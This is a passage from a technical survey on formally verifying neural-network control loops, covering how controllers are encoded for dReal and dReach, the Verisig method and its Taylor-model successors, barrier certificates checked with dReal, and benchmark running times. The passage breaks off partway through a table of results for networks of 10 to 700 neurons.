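Zufferey (2016) presented differential equations as a standard feature of dReal, which accepted them in a special input format called QF_NRA_ODE. dReal's web page on dReach still shows files in this format. dReal's developers now direct users of older versions to a newer one, dReal4.

dReal4 appears to have dropped differential equations. The dReal installation guide for version 4.21.06.2 lists the packages that the solver needs, and CAPD is no longer one of them. None of the command-line options concern differential equations either. This is indirect evidence, since the guide does not state that the developers removed the feature. A dReal project listing from late 2024 gives June 2024 as the date of the last update to dReal4.

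dReach itself still works, as Kundu and colleagues' experiments show. But anyone who wants to use it probably has to install an older version of dReal, with the CAPD library of that time. The current solver remains useful for formulas without differential equations, such as conditions on a neural network's output or on the zero level of a function.

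## Writing a neural controller into the formula

dReach's input format has no special syntax for neural networks, but it doesn't need any. A trained network is an ordinary function h, and a modeller can write it wherever the format allows an expression. If the controller acts at regular intervals, as digital controllers do, the network goes into the reset of a jump. If the modeller treats the controller as acting continuously, the network goes into the differential equation.

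A small control loop illustrates both options. The plant is dx/dt = u, and the controller is u = −2 tanh(x), a network with a single neuron that pushes x towards zero. The system starts with x between 0.8 and 1, and is unsafe if x is −0.1 or below.

### A controller that acts once per period

In a sampled loop, the controller reads the state every T time units and holds its output constant until the next reading. The water tanks of Bae and colleagues already work this way, with a timer τ that triggers a jump at the end of each period. For a neural controller, one mode is enough if the plant itself has only one:

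- Flow: dx/dt = f(x, u), du/dt = 0, dτ/dt = 1
- Invariant: τ ≤ T
- Guard: τ = T
- Reset: x′ = x, u′ = h(x), τ′ = 0

Here f describes the plant. The starting condition sets u = h(x) and τ = 0. A run of k periods has k flows and k − 1 jumps, so without the timer the formula is

init(x₀) ∧ u₀ = h(x₀) ∧ flow(x₀, u₀, x₀ᵗ) ∧ x₁ = x₀ᵗ ∧ u₁ = h(x₁) ∧ flow(x₁, u₁, x₁ᵗ) ∧ … ∧ unsafe(xₖ₋₁ᵗ)

The network appears in the formula k times, once for each reading. Every flow must run for exactly T except the last, which can stop earlier so that the formula also covers violations between two readings. To check only the end of the last period, a user can add τ = T to the goal.

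With T = 0.5 and two periods, the formula for the example states that there are values with

- 0.8 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and u₀ = −2 tanh(x₀)
- x₁ = x₀ + 0.5u₀ and u₁ = −2 tanh(x₁)
- x₂ = x₁ + 0.5u₁ and x₂ ≤ −0.1

The flows are written out here because u is constant during each period. For most plants they would remain integrals.

### A controller inside the differential equation

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, write the continuous loop as dx/dt = f(x, h(g(x))), where g(x) is what the controller measures. If it measures the whole state, the reachability formula is

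init(x₀) ∧ xᵗ = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), h(x(s))) ds ∧ unsafe(xᵗ)

with t between 0 and M. There are no jumps unless the plant has some of its own. (Tuncali and colleagues did not solve this formula. They used dReal to check a barrier certificate, which requires no integration.)

The two encodings describe different systems. In the continuous version of the example, dx/dt = −2 tanh(x), so sinh(x) is multiplied by e^(−2t) after time t and the state always stays positive. After one time unit, the state is between 0.120 and 0.158 in the continuous version, but between about 0.001 and 0.004 in the sampled version with T = 0.5. With T = 1, the same controller would take the state from 1 to −0.52 in one period, far into the unsafe set. A proof for the continuous loop therefore does not cover a digital controller unless someone also accounts for the delay between readings.

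### How many variables the network adds

Suppose the plant has n state variables and m control inputs, and the network has H hidden layers of N neurons each. For each period, the sampled encoding needs start and end values for the state, the control inputs and the timer, plus a duration and a mode, for a total of 2(n + m + 1) + 2 variables. Giving each neuron its own variable adds HN more per period.

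The table gives this count for the example and for three benchmark loops from *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021). The cart in these benchmarks is attached to a spring and carries a rotating weight.

| Loop | Hidden layers | Periods | Plant and timing | Neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh example | 1 × 1 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Pendulum | 2 × 25 | 25 | 250 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
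| Cart, small network | 3 × 25 | 15 | 210 | 1,125 | 1,335 |
| Cart, large network | 3 × 100 | 15 | 210 | 4,500 | 4,710 |

For comparison, the heart-cell formula that took dReal more than five hours had 616 variables. The pendulum's network has 700 weights, so its formula contains 17,500 products of a weight and a value.

The modeller can avoid the neuron variables by writing the whole network as one nested expression. This gives the solver fewer intervals to split, but the expression is very long. With one equation per neuron, the delta-weakening also lets every neuron be off by δ. If 25 neurons feed the output with weights of size 2, these errors can shift the control input by 50δ, or 0.05 at the default setting. With a nested expression, the equation for u allows an error of only δ. A delta-sat answer is therefore weaker evidence that the exact formula is satisfiable when every neuron has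 its own equation.

In the continuous encoding, the number of variables does not depend on the network. The pendulum would need six: two start values, two end values, a duration and a mode. The library that encloses the solutions of the differential equation must instead evaluate all 50 neurons and their derivatives at every time step.

### Why the decidability theorem still applies

Sigmoid and tanh are computable, and Gao and colleagues note that compositions of computable functions are computable too. The delta-decidability theorem therefore covers a whole network with any number of layers.

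The continuous encoding also requires the closed loop to be Lipschitz-continuous. The slope of tanh is at most 1 and that of the sigmoid at most 1/4, so a network with fixed weights is Lipschitz-continuous. The loop is too if the plant is Lipschitz-continuous over the allowed ranges. The control input has a finite range because the neurons' outputs are bounded. Both loops are deterministic if the plant is, so they meet the condition on invariants.

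Ivanov and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sigmoid networks by first turning the network into a hybrid automaton. The theorem doesn't require that step, and it also covers networks that use max{0, y}, which is not smooth but is computable and Lipschitz-continuous.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that exact reachability without a time limit is undecidable for sampled loops with ReLU networks, even if the plant only copies the control input into the next state. Their network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each pass carries out one step of a two-counter machine. This result does not conflict with the theorem, because a dReach formula bounds both the number of passes and the size of the counters.

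### Solving the example

The tanh example shows why a guaranteed answer can still take a lot of computation. Each period replaces x with x − tanh(x). This function never decreases, so evaluating it at the two ends of the starting interval gives the exact range, which is [0.136, 0.238] after one period and about [0.001, 0.004] after two. The loop is safe by a margin of about 0.1.

Plain interval evaluation ignores the link between x and tanh(x), so its lower bound is the smallest possible x minus the largest possible tanh(x). After one period this gives [0.038, 0.336], and after two it gives about [−0.29, 0.30]. The true set has shrunk almost to a point, but the computed interval is about three times as wide as the starting one and extends into the unsafe set.

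Splitting the starting interval helps. Two halves are not enough, since their lower bounds are about −0.15 and −0.14. Four equal pieces are:

| Start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|
| [0.80, 0.85] | [0.109, 0.186] | [−0.075, 0.077] |
| [0.85, 0.90] | [0.134, 0.209] | [−0.072, 0.076] |
| [0.90, 0.95] | [0.160, 0.234] | [−0.069, 0.075] |
| [0.95, 1.00] | [0.188, 0.260] | [−0.066, 0.074] |

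All the lower bounds are above −0.08, so no trajectory reaches −0.1 at the end of the second period and the answer is unsat. At δ = 0.001, the total slack is far smaller than the margin between these bounds and −0.1, so delta-sat would be wrong.

A solver that prunes in both directions could reach this answer without splitting. The second period can end at −0.1 or below only if tanh(x₁) ≥ x₁ + 0.1 at its start. Since x₁ is at least 0.038, tanh(x₁) must be at least 0.138, which raises the lower bound on x₁ to 0.139. Repeating the step raises it to 0.244. A third step requires tanh(x₁) ≥ 0.344, but x₁ is at most 0.336, so tanh(x₁) is at most 0.324 and the box is empty.

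This shortcut works well here because there is only one neuron, so a bound on the control input directly bounds the state. When 25 neurons feed one output, a bound on their sum hardly restricts any single neuron.

### More inputs and longer horizons

With plain evaluation, the number of pieces grows quickly. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so each extra period roughly doubles the width of the computed interval. After three periods, the same safety check needs eight pieces instead of four, and after ten it would need about a thousand. At ten periods, a loop with two state variables would need about a million boxes if both variables needed equally fine splitting, and a loop with four would need about 10¹².

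Better enclosures can avoid much of this growth, as Taylor models do within a flow. But dReal stores boxes between flows, and a sampled controller starts a new flow at every reading. dReach's main strength, using a SAT solver to search many mode sequences, doesn't help either when the plant has one mode, because a smooth network never switches modes and there are no alternative sequences to search.

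*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that a formula for T steps contains T copies of the network, which can make it intractable. Its other method unrolls only a few steps at a time, encloses the result in a box and starts again from that box. Each restart discards the relationships between the variables, so shorter unrollings take less computation but are less precise.

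*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) gives figures for this trade-off, although not for an SMT solver (a solver that combines logic with arithmetic, such as dReal). In the study, a network uses images to control a braking system ten times a second. Unrolling one step at a time took about 125 GPU-hours and proved 390 regions of the state space safe. Unrolling three steps took about three times as long (374 GPU-hours) and proved almost 15 times as many regions safe (5,739). According to the study, the time could grow exponentially for systems with more than two dimensions.

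For continuous loops, *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli, 2023) uses a specialised verification tool to bound the network. It combines these bounds with bounds on the plant in a larger system whose variables are the lower and upper limits of the state. A single trajectory of that system gives a box around all reachable states at each moment. The method is fast, but it produces one enclosure and does not search for a counterexample.

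### Published runs

No published run appears to use dReach, or dReal with differential equations, to solve a neural loop encoded in either of these two ways. The closest is a remark by Ivanov and colleagues, who considered dReach for their networks in automaton form. They describe it as less scalable than Flow* and report that it could not handle more than a few dozen variables in the examples they tried. (One version of their paper omits the "not", but the meaning is clear from context.) They give no network sizes or running times for dReach.

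Similar solvers have solved neural loops in which fixed formulas for each time step replace the differential equations. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used iSAT3, a successor of the iSAT solver, on a cart that balances a pole. The controller is a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives its size as 26 nodes. Each step covers 20 milliseconds. These are the times for the simpler of two properties:

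| Steps | Time covered | Plain encoding | With special functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 2.1 s | 0.34 s |
| 2 | 0.04 s | 95 s | 0.36 s |
| 3 | 0.06 s | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| 4 | 0.08 s | over 900 s | 0.43 s |
| 10 | 0.2 s | out of memory | 0.70 s |
| 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s |

The plain encoding breaks the network and the cart's equations into hundreds of elementary constraints, each with its own auxiliary variables. iSAT3 updates the same intervals many times in an unhelpful order and discards small improvements. Scheibler and colleagues added functions to the solver that compute the network's output and the cart's next state directly. The solver then only has to track five important values per step: the position and speed of the cart, the angle and angular speed of the pole, and the force. For three steps, this cut the solver's internal variables from 187,804 to 361.

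The 500-step result is less impressive than it looks, because the simpler property mostly requires computing forward from the starting states. Checking the harder property means determining whether the system can reach a given set of states, which is closer to a dReach question. For this property, the plain encoding covered two steps, and the longest reported run with the special functions covered ten. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that the method handles only short horizons and very basic safety properties. They attribute this to the network's nested exponentials, which make it very hard to deduce inputs from outputs.

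Their results also apply only to an approximation of the cart, because they replaced its differential equations with a Runge-Kutta method, a standard numerical scheme, and did not bound the method's error. As printed, the scheme's weights add to 7/6 instead of 1, so a cart at constant speed would travel a sixth too far. This may be a misprint, but if the program contained the same mistake, a validated enclosure would have exposed it.

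*Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) later added a pruning operator for the sigmoid to iSAT. Both this operator and an encoding of the sigmoid in basic arithmetic clearly outperformed an approximation of the function.

Sidrane and colleagues tested dReal itself, on discrete-time loops with ReLU networks. They compared it with their own tool, OVERT, which replaces the plant's nonlinear functions with piecewise-linear bounds and passes the result to an optimiser:

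| Loop | Hidden layers | Steps | dReal | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 × 25 | 25 | no answer in 12 hours | 77 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 3 × 25 | 15 | proved in 12,655 s | 79 s |

The cart result is dReal's only success here, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because the property would hold for any controller. The property requires the first state variable to stay between −2 and 2. The network affects that variable only through the term 0.1 sin(x₃), which always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. By a hand calculation, the variable stays within about ±1.2 for all 15 steps, whatever the network outputs. dReal still took three and a half hours to prove the property. In the pendulum loop, where the controller has to keep the pendulum from falling, dReal did not finish.

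Sidrane and colleagues conclude that general-purpose solvers such as dReal do not scale to neural networks. Two runs are limited evidence for this, and ReLU networks give a solver many case distinctions that tanh networks do not. But other work supports the conclusion. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), general SMT solvers hit a 12-hour time limit on nonlinear questions about a network alone, with no unrolling. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses dReal to check a network that represents a reachable set, and reports that this limits the network's size in practice. It also notes that dReal usually finds a counterexample in reasonable time if one exists, but that proving none exists can take a lot of computation.

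Researchers still use dReal for neural control loops, but mostly to check conditions that do not require unrolling the loop. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses it to check a stability condition, splitting the state space into boxes until each box either passes or becomes too small to split. Each check needs only one copy of the network, however long the system runs.

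## Verisig: turning a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton

A modeller can turn the network into its own hybrid automaton instead of writing it into a formula. Ivanov and colleagues did this in 2018 with Verisig, which joins the network's automaton to the plant's so an existing tool for hybrid systems can analyse the whole loop. They had replaced its central technique by 2021, so the method is now mainly of historical interest. They also used the construction to extend the delta-decidability result from dReach to neural controllers.

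### A neuron as a differential equation

The method relies on a property of the sigmoid σ: its slope is σ(1 − σ), which depends only on its current value. Suppose a neuron has the weighted input x, so its output is σ(x). Ivanov and colleagues define g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time unrelated to the plant's clock. This function starts at σ(0) = 1/2 for every x, and by the chain rule it follows

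dg/dt = x·g(1 − g)

At t = 1 it equals σ(x), so a tool that follows this equation for one time unit obtains the neuron's output. The equation contains only products.

Tanh works in the same way. Its slope is 1 − tanh², so g(t) = tanh(tx) starts at 0 and follows dg/dt = x(1 − g²). For a neuron with x = 0.9, g takes these values:

| Artificial time t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
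| Sigmoid | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.711 |
| Tanh | 0 | 0.221 | 0.422 | 0.588 | 0.716 |

### Layers as modes

Each hidden layer becomes one mode, in which all its neurons run side by side for one artificial time unit. A neuron needs two variables, one for its weighted input and one for g, and the next layer reuses them. A pass through the network goes as follows:

1. A starting mode holds the measurements and jumps immediately.
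2. The jump into a hidden layer computes the weighted inputs Wy + b from the previous values, then sets every g to 1/2 and the clock to 0.
3. In the hidden layer's mode, the weighted inputs stay constant and every g follows its own equation. The guard is t = 1 and the invariant is t ≤ 1, so the automaton must jump at exactly that moment.
4. The jump into the final mode computes the control input u from the last layer's values.

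Verisig turns a network with L layers (including the linear output layer) and N neurons per layer into an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and u.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, y₁ in [2, 3] and y₂ in [1, 2], and computes

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2)

Its automaton has three modes. At the lowest inputs, both neurons have a weighted input of 0.9 and reach 0.711, as in the table, so u is about 5.69. At the highest inputs, the weighted inputs are 1.4 and 1.5 and u is about 6.49. All the weights are positive, so u always lies between these two values.

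The printed definition has a slip. The final mode has the invariant t ≤ 0, but the jump into it leaves the clock at 1, so no trajectory could enter that mode. Anyone who copied the definition into dReach as printed would get unsat for every query about the network's output. The jump needs to reset the clock to 0.

In the closed loop, the plant's variables stay constant while the automaton passes through the network's modes. This amounts to assuming that the controller computes its output instantly.

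### Three decidability results

Ivanov and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm can decide exactly which outputs a network can produce. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. A sigmoid network adds the exponential function, and it was an open question whether statements with exponentials are decidable. Ivanov and colleagues cite a result that they are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. They prove that questions about a sigmoid network with rational parameters and any number of layers can be written as such statements if the conditions on its inputs and outputs are polynomial.

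The conjecture states that if n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then some n of the numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients, apart from the trivial 0 = 0. With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = iπ, for example, it implies that no such equation relates e and π. This helps with decidability because an algorithm must recognise when an expression is exactly zero, and the conjecture rules out zeros that algebra cannot explain. It was still unproven in October 2026, when *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) appeared, so the result for general networks remains conditional on it.

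For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture. They replace each input with an exponential. For a single neuron σ(y/2) with y between 0 and 2 ln 3, setting z = e^(−y/2) makes the output 1/(1 + z). Since z lies between 1/3 and 1, the output lies between 1/2 and 3/4. No exponential is left, so Tarski's method applies. The same substitution works for several inputs if all the weights are rational. A second hidden layer would introduce exponentials of fractions such as 1/(1 + z), which the substitution cannot remove.

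This proof requires the limits of z, and e^b for every bias b in the hidden layer, to be rational. A trained network practically never meets these conditions, because computers store biases as rational numbers and, by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, e^b is irrational for every rational b except zero. Ivanov and colleagues call the assumption mild because an arbitrarily small adjustment to the parameters can satisfy it. But a proof about the adjusted network does not automatically hold for the original. It would be safer to treat each bias as an extra input with a tiny range around its true value, since this can only add possible outputs.

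Delta-decidability holds without the conjecture or these conditions. Because the network is now a hybrid automaton, it follows from Gao and colleagues' theorem, as Ivanov and colleagues show in a short remark. Of their decidability results, only this one covers the plant's differential equations as well as the network.

The theorem requires bounds on time and the number of jumps. These bounds don't restrict the analysis of the network alone, because every pass takes L jumps and L − 1 time units. For the closed loop, Ivanov and colleagues state the safety question for all future times, but the theorem covers only a fixed number of control steps.

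### Flow* instead of dReach

All the published Verisig experiments, including those on scaling, use Flow*. Ivanov and colleagues had found that dReach could handle too few variables, while Flow* could handle a few hundred. They also expected Flow*'s approximations to be precise enough, because the sigmoid's equation is only mildly nonlinear. Flow* offers no decidability guarantee, so the delta-decidability result does not apply to the program that produced the proofs.

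The automaton form is particularly unsuited to dReach because dReach creates new variables for every flow. The Mountain Car controller in the Verisig paper has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output neuron with a tanh activation. Each control step takes three flows through the network, so 100 steps take 300 flows. With start and end values for the 32 network variables in each flow, the formula would have 19,200 variables, not counting those for the car. Writing the network directly into the formula, with one variable per neuron, would take 3,300 variables for the same 100 steps.

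### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. An underpowered car has to climb a hill on its right, and must first roll up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Its position p and velocity v change in discrete steps:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ)

The network takes p and v as inputs and outputs u, between −1 and 1. The car earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² at each step. The task is usually considered solved if a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that the controller earns at least 90 points from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

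They split this range by hand into 13 intervals because the network behaves very differently depending on where the car starts. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them, which cover 95% of the range, in 8 to 24 minutes each and about three hours in total. It failed on the interval from −0.6 to −0.59, where they then found a real counterexample, since a car starting at −0.6 earns only 88 points. They suggest that training included too few starts in that interval and that one could retrain the network there.

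For ten of the intervals, the bound on the reward follows from the bound on the number of steps. Flow* proved that the car reaches the goal within 100 steps, and the car can lose at most 10 points in 100 steps. For the other two intervals, with limits of 109 and 112 steps, the proof also had to show that the controller uses less than full power.

### A quadrotor that imitates a predictive controller

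A model predictive controller repeatedly uses a model of the plant to compute the best control inputs over a short horizon. This can take too long for real-time use, so engineers sometimes train a network to imitate the controller. Ivanov and colleagues did so for a quadrotor that follows a planned route between obstacles. The model's six variables are the quadrotor's positions and velocities relative to the plan.

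The best strategy always uses extreme values of pitch, roll and thrust, so the network, which has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons, picks one of eight combinations at each step. The goal was to prove that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its plan for 30 steps if it starts no more than 5 centimetres off in each horizontal direction. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting square into 16 smaller ones, and Flow* proved the property for all of them. Each smaller square took between 11 and 59 minutes, and all 16 took about seven and a half hours in total.

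Ivanov and colleagues found the quadrotor harder than Mountain Car because its network chooses among discrete actions. If the computed set contains states in which the network would choose different actions, Flow* must compute each option separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. dReach's SAT solver was built for this kind of branching, so the quadrotor might have been a better test for dReach than a smooth controller, but Ivanov and colleagues report no dReach times for it.

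### Deep networks and mixed-integer programs

To test how Verisig scales, Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car networks with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. They compared Verisig with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The MILP encloses each sigmoid between piecewise-linear functions with about 100 pieces and uses a binary variable to select each piece. A network with ten layers of 128 neurons would need about 128,000 binary variables.

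This comparison covers only the networks' outputs, not the closed loop, because the MILP cannot express the plant. The MILP was faster for small networks and for wide ones with few layers. But its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because Flow* repeats the same computation in every mode. The MILP's running time was also unpredictable. In one series, it solved the nine-layer network much faster than the eight-layer one.

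### A racing car in a hallway

The Mountain Car and quadrotor networks take the plant's state directly as input. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested Verisig on a small racing car whose network steers using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The car starts within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a hallway and drives for seven seconds, including a right-angled turn. The property to verify is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

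The sensor model makes this difficult. Each ray's distance depends on which wall it hits, so a small uncertainty about the car's position can lead to several cases that Flow* must follow separately. If a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a tiny change in heading also changes the distance a lot. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks used far fewer:

| Rays | Networks tried | Networks verified | Average time per piece of the starting range |
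|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 | 1.0 to 2.4 hours |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 61 | 2 | 0 | – |

The network accounted for only about 10% of the running time, and the car and its sensor for the rest. Two networks with 128 neurons per layer passed verification, while one with 64 did not. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a large, smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

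They then drove the real car ten times with each of the 21-ray networks, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the ordinary hallway. A reflected ray makes it look as if there is no wall, and the model does not include such faults. Grouping their results by whether Verisig had verified the network gives:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|
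| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. These numbers do not support the statement by Ivanov and colleagues that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in that setting. In the ordinary hallway, two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. The training algorithm was a better predictor of safety there. Networks trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG in 22 of 60.

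When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the turn in simulation, they saw similar crashes. They could not train a network that coped with these faults.

### Replacing the differential equation

Integrating g from t = 0 to t = 1 produces many unneeded intermediate values. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) therefore replace the integration with a Taylor model of each neuron. They bound the neuron's weighted input within an interval, expand the sigmoid around the interval's midpoint, and bound the error with Taylor's theorem.

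In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's weighted input x lies between 0.9 and 1.4. Around the midpoint, 1.15, the expansion is

σ(x) ≈ 0.7595 + 0.1827(x − 1.15) − 0.0474(x − 1.15)²

The sigmoid's third derivative is at most 0.048 in size on this range, so the error is at most 0.00013. A polynomial and a small remainder now replace the differential equation. Flow* already represents the plant's states as Taylor models, so the result still records how the control input depends on the starting state. The network's modes remain, but they contain no flow and take no artificial time.

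Most Mountain Car intervals now took about half a minute instead of more than ten minutes. On a cruise-control model, in which a car follows another that brakes suddenly, the time fell from over nine hours to about 25 minutes. Each piece of the racing-car problem took less than an hour, whereas some had taken more than a day with the original method. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor because more of its running time goes to the plant, which both versions handle the same way.

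Ivanov and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the MILP. The new version was about as fast on small networks and generally faster on large ones. For the cruise-control network, most MILP runs took more than an hour, and the team stopped some after 24 hours.

### Verisig 2.0

The Taylor models' remainders still grow from layer to layer, because the arithmetic encloses part of each polynomial in a box. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) adapts two remedies from earlier work on differential equations. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates before each layer so that a box fits the set more closely, much as CAPD's tilted shapes do. Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model whose remainder has grown too large with a slightly larger set that has no remainder. In Verisig 2.0, this set is an ordinary box. dReal makes a similar replacement after every flow, but Verisig 2.0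 does so only when the remainder exceeds 1% of the set's range.

Verisig 2.0 can also compute the neurons of a layer in parallel. The table compares it with the earlier Taylor-model version, with times in seconds for one small starting region each:

| Loop | Hidden layers | Earlier version | 2.0, one core | 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 33 | 52 | 48 |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | not proved | 4,311 | 1,241 |
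| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 | 703 | 697 | 636 |
| Three-variable benchmark | 3 × 100 | 1,063 | 196 | 51 |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 | not proved | 1,512 | 529 |
| Racing car, 21 rays | 2 × 64 | 52,021 | 3,654 | 3,411 |

Ivanov and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 21 times over the earlier version, reached on the three-variable benchmark with 40 cores. On one core, the gain on that benchmark is about fivefold. For the racing car, most of the gain does not depend on parallel computing, since one core is already 14 times as fast. But the earlier version's time of 52,021 seconds (more than 14 hours) is hard to reconcile with the journal article's figure of less than an hour per piece for a network of the same size. Unless the two studies used different networks or settings, the true gain on the racing car is much smaller.

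## A neural steering controller checked with a barrier certificate

Verisig and dReach both follow a control loop forward in time, so their proofs cover only a fixed time horizon. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all future times. It is a function of the state whose zero level set separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and no trajectory crosses that set toward the unsafe side. Neither condition involves time, so dReal can check both without unrolling the loop.

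### Three conditions on one function

Suppose the closed loop follows dx/dt = f(x), where f already contains the network. Tuncali and colleagues call a differentiable function B a strict barrier certificate if

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
3. ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

Here ∇B is the vector of partial derivatives of B, so the product in condition 3 is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory.

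To see why this implies safety, suppose a trajectory went from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would start at or below zero and end above it. Let T be the moment B first starts to exceed zero. Since B changes continuously, it equals zero at T. But by condition 3 it is falling then, so it must be negative just afterwards, which contradicts the choice of T. The argument works for any T, however large.

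The one-neuron loop dx/dt = −2 tanh(x) starts with x between 0.8 and 1 and is unsafe when x is −0.1 or below. The function B(x) = −0.05 − x is a barrier certificate for it. B is negative at the start and at least 0.05 in the unsafe set. Where B is zero, at x = −0.05, B is decreasing at a rate of about 0.1, since dB/dt = 2 tanh(−0.05). B therefore cannot rise through zero, so the loop never reaches the unsafe set.

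Condition 3 does not cover a sampled controller, which holds each output until the next sample and can therefore push the state across the zero level. For discrete time, *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) instead requires B(next state) ≤ γB(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, for some γ ≥ 0. With γ = 0, the function above meets this condition if the controller acts every 0.5 time units, but not if it acts every 1 time unit, because the first step can then overshoot into the unsafe set.

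### The car and its controller

Tuncali and colleagues applied the method to a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed V and can only change its turn rate u. The car has to follow a straight line. Its state consists of its distance d from the line and the angle θ between its heading and the line. Their equations simplify to

dd/dt = V sin θ

dθ/dt = −u

The controller is a network that reads d and θ and outputs u. It has one hidden layer and uses tanh activations in both the hidden and output layers. With N hidden neurons, it has 4N + 1 weights and biases. Tuncali and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary search that penalised distance, angle and steering effort along a path of straight segments.

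The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ between −π/16 and π/16, about 11 degrees to either side. It is unsafe if d leaves the range from −5 to 5 or if θ comes within a tiny margin of 90 degrees in either direction. The initial states form a small rectangle inside a larger one, and everything outside the larger one is unsafe.

### From simulations to a proof

Tuncali and colleagues look for a barrier certificate of the form B = W − ℓ, where ℓ is a constant and W is a quadratic function:

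W = a·d² + b·dθ + c·θ²

They simulate the car from random starting states and require W to be positive and to decrease along the simulated trajectories. These requirements are linear in a, b and c, so a linear program can find suitable coefficients quickly.

The samples don't cover the states between them, so dReal searches the region between the two rectangles for a state where W's rate of change is at least −10⁻⁶. An unsat result proves that W decreases throughout this region. The search excludes the initial rectangle because the car can settle on the line there, and W then stops decreasing. If dReal returns delta-sat, Tuncali and colleagues start a new simulation from the state it found, add the resulting constraints and solve the linear program again.

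A controller with a single neuron, u = tanh(d + 2θ), shows how a counterexample helps. Let V = 1, and suppose the linear program first returns W = d² + 3θ². At d = 3 and θ = 0, the car is driving parallel to the line, so its distance from the line is not changing. Whenever θ = 0, W changes at the rate −b·d·u, where b is the coefficient of d·θ in W. Here b is zero, so W does not decrease. dReal would report such a state as a counterexample, and the new constraint would force b to be positive.

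With b = 2, the function W = d² + 2dθ + 3θ² passes the check. It decreases at a rate of at least 0.07 everywhere between the rectangles, according to a hand calculation.

The last step is to choose ℓ so that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains every initial state and no unsafe one. The largest value of W in the initial rectangle is about 1.51, at two of its corners. The ellipse first touches the unsafe set at ℓ ≈ 4.93, where θ reaches 90 degrees. Any ℓ between these two values works, and with ℓ = 2 the car never gets more than 1.74 from the line. Tuncali and colleagues find ℓ the same way, using the corners and the outer boundary. They then use dReal to check that the ellipse contains every initial state and no unsafe one. If either check fails, they try other values by binary search.

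### Running times for 10 to 1,000 neurons

Tuncali and colleagues tested 12 network sizes and averaged the times over 30 runs for each, with different initial simulations. These are some of the results:

| Hidden neurons | Candidates tried | Time per dReal query on W | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 s | 55 s |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 1.7 | 380 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379 s | 643 s |
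| 700 | 1.0 | 19 s | 76 s |
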